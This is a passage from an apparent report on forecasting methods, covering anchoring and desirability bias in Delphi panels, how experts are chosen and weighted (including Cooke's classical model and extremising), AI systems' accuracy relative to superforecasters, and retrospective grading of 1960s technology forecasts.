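A single-figure answer doesn't show how uncertain the respondent is, and Dalkey found that his students were far less certain than the spread of their single answers implied. Asking for a range only partly solves this, because people make their ranges too narrow. Soll and Klayman reported in 2004 that true answers fell inside people's ranges much less often than people expected. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

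People who named a range in one step were more overconfident than people who gave the low end and the high end separately. Considering each end separately probably makes people look for reasons the answer might be very low and then for reasons it might be very high. Rowe and Wright warn against asking for the median first, because it can anchor the other figures too close to it. But in Soll and Klayman's experiments, people who also gave a middle estimate produced wider ranges than those who gave only the two ends. So the evidence for asking about the two ends separately is stronger than the evidence for asking for the median at any particular point in the sequence.

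Figures the organisers supply can be even stronger anchors. In the mid-1930s, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to forecast the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. When 246 people answered without any information, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 100,000 to 1 million. Another 376 people saw the true figures for the past five years, ending at 35,100, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 33,000 to 38,000. When McGregor then showed the first group figures that were five times too high, the middle half of their new forecasts ran from 160,000 to 180,000.

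Relative to the size of the forecasts, the misled group agreed about as closely as the correctly informed one, so a reader could not have told from the interquartile range that one group was wrong by a factor of about five. Background figures that organisers include in an item, or that a resource analyst supplies between rounds, can therefore greatly improve a forecast or ruin it, depending on whether the figures are right.

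### Very small probabilities

Anchors matter most when the probability is close to zero, because people have little experience with such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among people who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events with their odds.

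The two groups probably did not hold such different views about the future of humanity. Percentages make tiny probabilities awkward to express. Written as a percentage, 1 in 15 million has five zeros after the decimal point. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so a respondent may write 1% or 5% to mean that extinction is very unlikely but possible. In the other format, large numbers are as easy to write as small ones, and the examples suggest that large numbers are normal.

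The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the difference each caused. It also does not show that the lower figure is right. People's estimates of known death rates give some indication. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how many Americans die of rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones such as heart disease. If the same tendency affects forecasts, the public's percentages for very unlikely events are probably too high, but no record of past extinctions can show by how much.

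The format also affects the average. Suppose 95 people in a group of 100 put a risk at one in a million and the other five put it at 10%. The mean is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the typical answer, almost entirely because of those five people. The median is still one in a million, but if most people write 1% because the format makes that seem like the natural small number, the median will be wrong too.

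### Wanting and expecting

People may also forecast what they want to happen, which researchers call desirability bias. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own business's chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses is as low as 33%. They present this gap as an example of the "inside view", in which people concentrate on the details of their own case and ignore how similar cases turned out, so not all of it comes from wishful thinking.

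How much people's wishes bias their forecasts depends on the type of question. When people in experiments guess whether the next card will be a winning one, they more often predict the card that would earn them money, even though they know the odds. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007 and found good evidence for the bias in such games but much less elsewhere. Later experiments by Windschitl and colleagues found that people's wishes affected which outcome they predicted but had little effect on the probabilities they stated. A plausible reason is that someone unsure which outcome to name may as well name the one they hope for, whereas a probability lets them report their uncertainty.

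Delphi studies often ask the same people how desirable and how probable a development is. In 1964 the automation panel rated ten measures against unemployment for effectiveness, desirability and probability. Gordon and Helmer found that the three sets of ratings were highly correlated. The panel considered retraining workers both desirable and probable, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation both undesirable and improbable. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would a correct belief that governments tend to adopt measures that experts favour.

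The war panel's last question was more directly open to the bias. Panellists estimated how much lower the risk of war would be if governments vigorously pursued the measures they themselves favoured. They had just proposed and ranked these measures, so they were poorly placed to judge how well they would work. The panel's median probability of war in the next ten years fell by 75%, although the typical panellist's own figure fell by only 25%. Gordon and Helmer saw even the smaller reduction as strong evidence of optimism.

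In a 2011 study of Delphi data, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht found that panellists who considered a development desirable tended to think it more probable. They proposed estimating this relationship from the answers and removing its effect from the forecast. The correction requires a desirability rating from every panellist, and it assumes that desire influences expectation. If panellists instead come to like what they think is inevitable, or if both answers reflect knowledge of the subject, the correction removes information along with the bias.

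### What organisers can do

One remedy is to give each version of the question to half the respondents, as in the AI surveys, so that the organisers can measure the effect of the format and publish it with the result. Averaging the two results also avoids relying entirely on either version. This works best if the true answer lies between them, which is not guaranteed. If both formats make people too optimistic, the average will be too optimistic as well.

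Organisers can also give both versions to the same person and point out any contradiction. Rowe and Wright recommend coherence checks such as asking for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, then letting forecasters resolve any inconsistency themselves. In the worked example above, the researcher would learn that one answer implied 2056 and the other 2094, and would have to choose a date or explain the difference. Resolving the contradiction makes the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and people may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

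Precise resolution rules deal with vagueness by stating in writing, and in advance, what will count as the event, who will decide and by which source. Without them, a forecast cannot be scored. A common test is to imagine a clairvoyant who can see the future but cannot read the author's mind. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the question meant, the question is not ready. "Reliable weather forecasts" fails this test, whereas a specified error in the temperature forecast five days ahead, as published by a named weather service, passes it.

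But even when the rules define an event perfectly, the two ways of asking for a date can produce different answers. Rules can also replace the question people care about with one that is easier to settle. The automation panel's machine with an IQ score above 150 is much easier to check for than "the most significant intelligence on earth", but we can infer little from the date given for the first about when machines would become the second.

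Where similar events have happened before, organisers can ask about frequencies. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley in which students answered general knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The students were overconfident about individual answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. For the entrepreneurs, Rowe and Wright suggest asking what proportion of new businesses survive and using that as the forecast for their own. This remedy has good experimental support but needs a class of comparable cases, which exists for new businesses but not for the first machine that can do every human task.

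Reference probabilities help people express very small numbers. They can be a list of events with known odds, as in the extinction experiment, or an imaginary urn of coloured balls. In the urn method, the respondent chooses between betting on the event and betting on drawing a red ball, and the organisers vary the number of red balls until the respondent has no preference. That share of red balls is the respondent's probability, which the respondent never has to state. An urn with 1,000 balls cannot represent a probability between zero and one in 1,000, so risks as small as those in the extinction experiment need a different scale.

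The extinction experiment shows how strongly such aids can change the answers, but not whether they make them more accurate. The reference events can also act as anchors. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some people that about 50,000 Americans die in motor accidents each year and others that about 1,000 die by electrocution. The first group gave higher estimates for other causes of death. Organisers who use reference events should therefore choose examples across a wide range of probabilities and test whether a different list changes the forecast.

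## Choosing and weighting the people asked

People answer even a well-worded question differently, so organisers have to decide whom to ask and whether to give some answers more weight. Gordon and Helmer assumed that a panel should consist of experts. Other researchers have tested whether experts forecast better than informed outsiders, and the results are less favourable to experts than one might expect.

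### Experts and informed outsiders

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about new technology and its effects with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the relevant field was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Wise could use only the predictions people had left on record, so the experts and the outsiders may not have addressed equally hard questions.

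Two years earlier, Sackman had written that laymen's and experts' results were "indistinguishable in many cases". But he also complained that Delphi organisers picked their experts loosely, which weakens the comparison, because a panel with few real experts would probably answer much as laymen do.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest test of experts' forecasts and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as whether a figure would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules, such as giving all three outcomes equal chances or assuming the latest trend would continue. The average expert did about as well as the equal-chances rule, and the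 experts did not clearly beat crude extrapolation in any subject. Outcomes they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

In Tetlock's research, specialists forecast their own subjects no better than experts from other fields did. Both groups beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so knowledge helped, but the gain seems to stop at about the level of a well-read outsider. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one theory, and those the media sought out most tended to be less accurate.

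Other evidence is more favorable to experts. In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician whose weighting method appears below, and two colleagues tested experienced and inexperienced specialists. The experienced specialists did much better on questions within their field and about equally well on questions outside it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Overall, the domain experts were as accurate as the superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments.

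These results are compatible if expertise helps most when the expert has often seen how similar cases turned out, as Helmer and Rescher's physician has and political forecasters rarely have.

Formal training in a quantitative subject is not a reliable guide either. Dalkey expected science students to estimate better than humanities students, but concluded the opposite. Among the men, humanities students averaged the 75th percentile for accuracy and physical science students the 44th. Among the women, however, humanities students had the lowest average of any subject, at the 26th percentile, so the result may have little to do with the subjects themselves.

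### How a panel comes to lean one way

Specialists also tend to be optimistic about their own field. The economist Gunther Tichy reported in 2004 that in Austria's technology Delphi, the panellists who rated their own expertise highest were more optimistic than those who knew the topic less well. Specialists may know about technical progress that outsiders have missed, but they may also underrate the difficulty of manufacturing and selling the result. Many of them depend on funding for the field, and people are more likely to enter a field if they expect it to succeed.

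Experts can also lean towards pessimism. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who survey their colleagues about American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts alongside a version corrected for their pessimism. Such a correction needs earlier forecasts with known outcomes, and it assumes that the experts will remain too pessimistic to the same degree.

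Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, reached the opposite conclusion from Tichy. They studied Japan's fifth national survey, whose respondents included people with little expertise in the relevant disciplines, and concluded that asking only experts would make the survey more reliable. The survey was about five years old at the time and most of its dates still lay ahead, so they could not settle the question by checking its accuracy. Narrowing the panel to top specialists may improve the answers to technical questions but also make the predicted dates too early.

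Not everyone invited to a survey answers, and this can skew the result. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom half expect a development by 2040 (the optimists) and half by 2060. If 30% of the optimists reply but only 15% of the rest, the panel has 150 optimists and 75 others, and its median is 2040. If a third of those 75 drop out before the second round and all the optimists stay, the optimists' share rises from 67% to 75%. Inviting 10,000 researchers with the same split of views and the same response rates would produce the same median with a much smaller margin of error.

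Organisers can partly check for bias caused by people not replying by comparing those who reply at once with those who reply after several reminders, since late repliers probably resemble those who never reply. They can also telephone a small sample of those who never replied and ask them a single question. Neither check reveals bias in the original invitation list, which organisers often draw from their own contacts.

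### What self-ratings measure

Organisers who cannot tell which panellists know most can ask them to rate their own knowledge. In several of Dalkey's experiments, students rated their confidence or competence on each question, usually from 1 to 5. He expected the students with the highest ratings to be more accurate than the whole group, but they did no better in any test. The correlation between accuracy and self-rating varied from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another.

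The ratings were much more useful when averaged over the whole group. When two groups answered the same 20 questions, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.81, so both groups tended to feel sure or unsure about the same questions. The higher a group's average rating on a question, the smaller the error of its answer. One person's rating reflects self-assurance as well as knowledge. Averaging largely removes the differences in self-assurance, leaving a measure of how hard the question is.

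Dalkey then combined the average rating with the spread of the answers. The two had a correlation of only 0.40, so each provided some information that the other didn't. When the average rating was 3 or more and the answers were close together, the group's answer was typically off by about 15%. When the rating was just as high but the answers were widely spread, it was off by a factor of almost 5, though some of these categories contained few cases. Dalkey thought that a Delphi study could use the two measures to show how much to trust each answer.

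This finding is a reason to collect self-ratings, but not to give more weight to people who rate themselves highly. It comes from factual questions, where students usually have some sense of whether they have met the subject before. A panel asked about technology in fifty years may instead feel confident because its members have all read the same optimistic reports.

Dalkey also thought that including less knowledgeable people did little harm, because their answers improved most after feedback. Even the best-informed panellist lacks some information that others have, so a wider panel can in principle do better than its best member if the procedure brings that information out. Dalkey could not measure how much of it his own procedure had brought out.

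### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A simple average gives everyone equal weight. If the organisers knew exactly how accurate each person was, they could do better. When people's errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each person's error. For the two forecasters in the discussion of averaging, whose typical errors are 10 and 15, equal weights give a typical error of 9.0. The best weights, about 69% and 31%, lower it to 8.3. If the organisers mistake the worse forecaster for the better one and reverse the weights, the error rises to 10.8.

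The possible gain is therefore 0.7 and the possible loss 1.8. If the two forecasters' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the worse forecaster will have the better record about one time in five after five scored questions, and one time in nine after ten. Panels that forecast decades ahead usually have no scored questions at all. In large groups, the people with the best short records are also disproportionately lucky, and their luck does not carry over to the next question.

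Such records are noisy. When Dalkey compared his students' accuracy on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions, the correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.6, which is too weak to rank the students reliably on ten questions.

Organisers without scores sometimes use reputation instead. In several studies that used Cooke's method, weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them did about as well as weighting them equally. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance.

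Forecasters can also be selected by the quality of their written reasons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) took the first thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament, ranked them by various measures of the forecaster and the explanation, and kept the best ten or twenty. It was harder for these selections to beat the median of all thirty than the mean. Selection probably helps partly by removing wild forecasts, which already have little influence on the median.

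### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method, known as the classical model, weights experts by testing them during the study. Analysts first write test questions about quantities in the experts' field whose true values the analysts know or will soon know. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable, because in the 1988 study they did not predict how well people answered questions in their field. For each quantity, the experts typically give three figures, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. They do the same for the quantities the study is really about.

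The analysts then score each expert's statistical accuracy. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high one. With *N* test questions, observed shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the analysts calculate

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and find the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. That probability is the score.

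Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For expert A, one true value falls below the low figure, four fall in each of the middle intervals and one falls above the high figure, which gives a *D* of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. For expert B, the counts are three, two, two and three, so six of the ten true values lie outside B's ranges. *D* is 15 and the score is 0.002.

The analysts also score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. They multiply this score by the statistical accuracy score to get each expert's weight, then combine the experts' probability distributions in a weighted average. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight, and the analysts choose the threshold that gives the combined forecast the best score. In the example, A would get nearly all the weight, since informativeness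 usually varies much less than accuracy.

In 33 professional studies done after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. In 25 of the studies, however, at least one expert scored acceptably. Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined forecast in 26 studies, weighting them equally did so in 3, and averaging their figures for each percentile did so in 4.

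That comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to score them. A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecast. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights no longer reliably beat equal weights. Cooke objected that leaving out a question an expert had answered badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani later tried every possible split of the questions and found that performance weights still did better, and that their advantage grew as more questions were used to set the weights.

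With few test questions, one answer can change the weights a lot. If the true value for just one question had fallen below A's low figure instead of just above it, A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. The method also needs good test questions, which are hard to write for quantities decades away. It suits engineering and public health better than predicting when inventions will appear. The World Health Organization, for example, used it to estimate the burden of foodborne disease.

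### Selecting people by past accuracy

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, had far more scores. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which university teams forecast several hundred political and economic events, most of them less than a year away. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, and after the first year it picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. By the project's account, its combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group, a simple average of ordinary volunteers, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

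Several measures together produced those margins. The project trained its volunteers, let some of them work in teams, gave more weight to people with good records and recent forecasts, and extremised the averages. The evidence for selection in particular is that about 70% of the superforecasters kept their place in the top 2% from one year to the next. If luck had put them there, they would have fallen back towards the average.

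A later paper, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), gives Brier scores for a new set of 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test. The median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.111, better than the 0.145 for the median of about 49 members of the public. Selection therefore mattered much more than group size. Both medians gave everyone in the group equal weight.

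Past scores are most useful for choosing a group, after which a plain median is hard to improve on. Choosing a group only takes a rough division into better and worse forecasters, but setting exact weights requires knowing precisely how much better each one is. Most of the superforecasters' questions closed within months, so their records are evidence about short-term forecasts. It is much harder to test whether their skill extends to questions decades away.

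### Extremising

When several people give an event a probability above 50%, the average is often too cautious, even if each of them is well calibrated. Suppose the event starts at even odds and three people each have one piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. If they all have the same piece, the group's forecast should be 70%. If the three pieces are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of their forecasts is 70% in both cases.

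Extremising corrects for this by pushing an averaged probability away from 50%. A common version averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by a factor *d*:

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = (*d*/*n*) × Σ ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

*P* is the extremised forecast and the *p* are the *n* individual forecasts. Three forecasts of 70% combine to 70% when *d* = 1 and to 93% when *d* = 3. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed *d* = √3, or about 1.73, which gives 81%.

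Jonathan Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave a second reason for extremising in 2014. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so when the right answer is 95%, careless errors have more room to go down than up and pull the mean towards 50%. This does not affect the median, so it needs less extremising than the mean.

Alur and colleagues tested the method on forecasts by an AI system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Averaging ten runs gave a Brier score of 0.1140 on the 498 questions. Extremising with *d* = √3 lowered it to 0.1085, and applying the same factor to the ordinary mean gave 0.1076. This is a fair out-of-sample test because they took the factor from Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to the questions. A factor they had fitted to a different set of questions helped less, with a score of 0.1104. The superforecasters' median improved most with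 a factor of 1.72, close to √3, though Alur and colleagues fitted that value to the same questions they scored it on.

Extremising makes forecasts worse when the average is already well calibrated. If events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.210, and moving those forecasts to 81% worsens it to 0.223. Extremising should therefore help least in a Delphi panel whose members have already shared their evidence between rounds, and it cannot correct a group whose average is on the wrong side of 50%.

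### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, researchers have put the same questions to AI systems, usually language models that search the news before giving a probability. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found superforecasters still clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The median public forecast had fallen from second to 22nd in the ForecastBench ranking in a year. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between the best model and superforecasters at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November.

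In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of the newer questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that improving machines are being compared with people's performance at one point in the past. The objection is fair, but other tests have given people and machines the same questions at the same time.

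Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has run a contest between the median forecast of the ten best AI systems and that of ten professional forecasters, whose answers the systems cannot see. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

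AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a company post by Thinking Machines and the forecasting firm Mantic, reports that Mantic's system beat the community's combined forecast and most professionals in autumn 2025. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that an AI system led the summer 2026 Cup in late August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

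The best AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. Market prices are a harder benchmark. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions, and Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the site by August, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten that price. It is less clear how well AI systems do on other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

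### Adding AI forecasts to a human average

Adding an AI forecast to a human one helps if the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, whose prices are themselves a combined human forecast. The market scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126, where lower is better. A weighted average with about two thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, better than either alone, on questions they had not used to set the weights. On 76 easier market questions, the market scored 0.097, the AI system 0.075, and the combination 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone.

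The same thing happened in a tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, where the best AI model did better alone than when combined with the best human evaluator or in any larger group the researchers tried, according to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). People may gain more from working with an AI system than from having their finished forecasts averaged with the system's. In a preregistered experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people who could consult an AI assistant made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than those of a control group.

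Adding many AI systems to a panel improves its average forecast much less than adding many people. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches. All four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the market's Brier score. By the formula for shared error, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones, so an organiser who puts ten such AI systems on a panel of twenty in effect gives half the votes to one forecaster.

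Choosing AI systems well is more important than having many. Metaculus selected its AI teams on one set of questions and scored them on another. In the spring, the best system alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored about −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to divide five forecasts among five models was to take two from one model, one each from three others and none from the fifth. This is because a forecast from a different model that is nearly as good adds more than another one from the same model.

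## The record of long-range technology panels

Tests of superforecasters and AI systems mostly use questions that close within a year. The 1964 panels gave dates decades ahead, and many of those dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with events.

Gordon and Helmer made the comparison easier by turning the panels' medians into short sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. In the 1984 sketch, doctors routinely transplant organs, machines translate languages, people live on a permanent Moon base, and astronauts have flown past Mars and Venus. In the 2000 sketch, astronauts have landed on Mars, fusion provides power, ocean farms provide food, and regional weather control is past the experimental stage.

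In the table below, an event counts as a hit if it happened by about the panel's median date or within the panel's interquartile range, judged by the item's wording.

| Item | Forecast (interquartile range) | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | Satellites covered all three main oceans from 1969 | Hit |
| Crewed Moon landing and return | Between 1968 and 1970 | July 1969 | Hit |
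| Oral contraceptive or other simple, cheap and effective fertility control | 1970 (1970–1983) | On sale in the US from 1960, in wide use by 1970 | Hit, but partly true already |
| Permanent Moon base for ten people | By 1984 | None so far | Miss |
| Crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus | By 1984 | None so far | Miss |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station by 2000 | Miss |
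| World population in 1984 | 4.3 billion | About 4.8 billion | 10% too low |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion | 16% too low |
| World population in 2100 | 8 billion | Passed in 2022 | Too low unless population falls |

Some of these verdicts depend on interpretation. American regulators had approved the pill four years before the study came out, so the contraceptive item is a hit only because the panel meant something cheap, simple and widely available. Fusion is a miss because the sketch of 2000 describes it as a source of energy. A grader who accepted a laboratory demonstration could date it to 2022, when an American experiment first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put in. That is still 22 years after the panel's upper quartile.

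Most of the panel's correct forecasts were for near-term developments already under way. The United States had committed in 1961 to landing people on the Moon, and its first communication satellites were in orbit when the panel answered. The space panel's forecasts for later dates assumed that this effort would continue. When the United States stopped sending people to the Moon after 1972, the forecasts of a permanent base, propellant mining there and a landing on Mars all failed. These misses came from one wrong assumption about budgets, so counting them separately overstates how many mistakes the panel made.

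The population panel expected growth to slow sooner than it did. It forecast average growth of about 1.6% a year up to 1984, but the actual rate was about 1.9%, so the population was much larger by the time growth slowed. The panel's questions ended at 2050. The figure of 8 billion for 2100 comes from a list of developments that Gordon and Helmer explicitly offered as conceivable, not as predictions. RAND's own look back at the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), puts the error at about 80 years, because the world had 7.8 billion people by 2020. The error looks smaller when measured in people, since United Nations projections from 2024 give about 10 billion for 2100, which would make that figure about a fifth too low.

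Bauman writes that many of the 1964 predictions came true, but the grading is generous in places. For the item on guaranteed economic minima for the whole world, Bauman mentions that a few countries have experimented with basic incomes. Bauman also attributes the breeding of intelligent animals for labour to "one expert" and the control of gravity to one panellist. But the science panel's median date for each fell in the twenty-first century, so at least half the panel thought each had an even chance of happening by that date.

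### A stricter count

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) scored the RAND study alongside 15 other documents for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology found 761 forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to check, and established the outcomes of 435. The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

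By this rule, 11 of the 61 RAND forecasts (18%) succeeded, although Mullins prints 16%. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time. For comparison, Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed. The window for a forecast *t* years ahead is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, which averages 12.1 years over forecasts of 1 to 36 years. If the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the guess succeeds 12.1/59 of the time, or about 21%.

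After Mullins removed a few extreme errors, forecasts from expert opinion scored 17%, below the random guess. The difference was not statistically significant, and Mullins concluded that all the methods beat guessing. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the experts did better than chance.

Other features of the scoring make the RAND panels look worse than they were. Mullins's examples are dated 1984 and 2000, the years of Gordon and Helmer's sketches, although the panels' own medians were often earlier. The science panel dated general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases to 1994, but Mullins scored it as a forecast for 2000. A forecast made in 1964 about 1984 counts as correct only if the event happens between 1978 and 1990, so the satellite system, which the space panel correctly expected around 1968, would fail because it arrived too early. The later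 dates may partly explain why, among the expert forecasts that came true, the event happened on average six years before the date Mullins used.

A simpler calculation avoids the problem with the windows. The items in the sketches had median dates no later than the year of the sketch, so if the panels had been well calibrated, at least half of the events should have happened by that year. When Mullins checked, about two decades after the later sketch, only 22 of the 61 expert forecasts had come true. The panels were therefore too optimistic about whether events would happen, although those that did happen often came early.

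Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only events that have happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. It therefore excludes forecasts of a Moon base or a Mars landing, which may be wrong by many decades.

The comparison between methods is also weak because they were applied to different subjects. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, while the trend forecasts came from three documents, about space technology, agriculture and the growth of cities. City populations change slowly and can be projected from existing figures. The gap between 48% and 17% may therefore have as much to do with urban growth being easier to predict than scientific breakthroughs as with any difference between trends and experts.

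The success rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years. The permitted error grows with the length of the forecast, from 3 years for a ten-year forecast to 9 for a thirty-year one, so equal success rates suggest that errors grow roughly in proportion to length, as disagreement did within the 1964 panels. An earlier study by the same group, which also included shorter forecasts, had found that technology forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

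### Vague items and their graders

Mullins's researchers rated how much interpretation each forecast needed. In the RAND study, 46% of the forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot, and only a quarter needed none. Some items seemed to describe things that already existed in 1964. The weapons panel expected light rocket-type arms for individual soldiers, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Vaccines against particular diseases were also decades old, so the item on general immunisation probably meant a single treatment that protects against many. The researchers assumed they had misunderstood such forecasts, but they still had to score them.

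The best-known comparison with the Delphi studies comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Kahn and Wiener compiled the list without an anonymous panel or successive rounds. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the items independently on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and averaged their grades. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the experts judged about 45% of the items accurate. They gave their best grades to cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting to homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

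Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to happen, or only that each had a good chance. The book supports the first reading, because it then lists 25 less likely innovations at "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities of up to 83%, and the first hundred must have been likelier than that. If they gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. Even at 65% per item, the score would have been 0.29.

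Albright's 45% does not show whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than a Delphi panel would have, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same 100 items, and the RAND panels answered different questions. Mullins applied the 30% rule to a different set of forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes out of 32, or 38%.

The judges agreed most about plainly worded items such as satellite broadcasting and least about vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Grading old predictions tends to cause such disagreements. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, used a collection of graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The data collector had marked one of them correct, Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would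 control all aircraft. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes, the collector proposed changing the verdict to "ambiguous", and the reader replied that it was a full miss.

One way round the problem is to ask the people who made the forecast, since they know what they meant. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the panellists from a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the panellists were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling concluded that the exercise cast considerable doubt on the value of the original study. The review tested only the nearer dates, because at most eight years had passed. Disappointed panellists may also judge their own work harshly, though they had less reason to be lenient than an organisation reviewing its own method.

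### Japan's realisation rates

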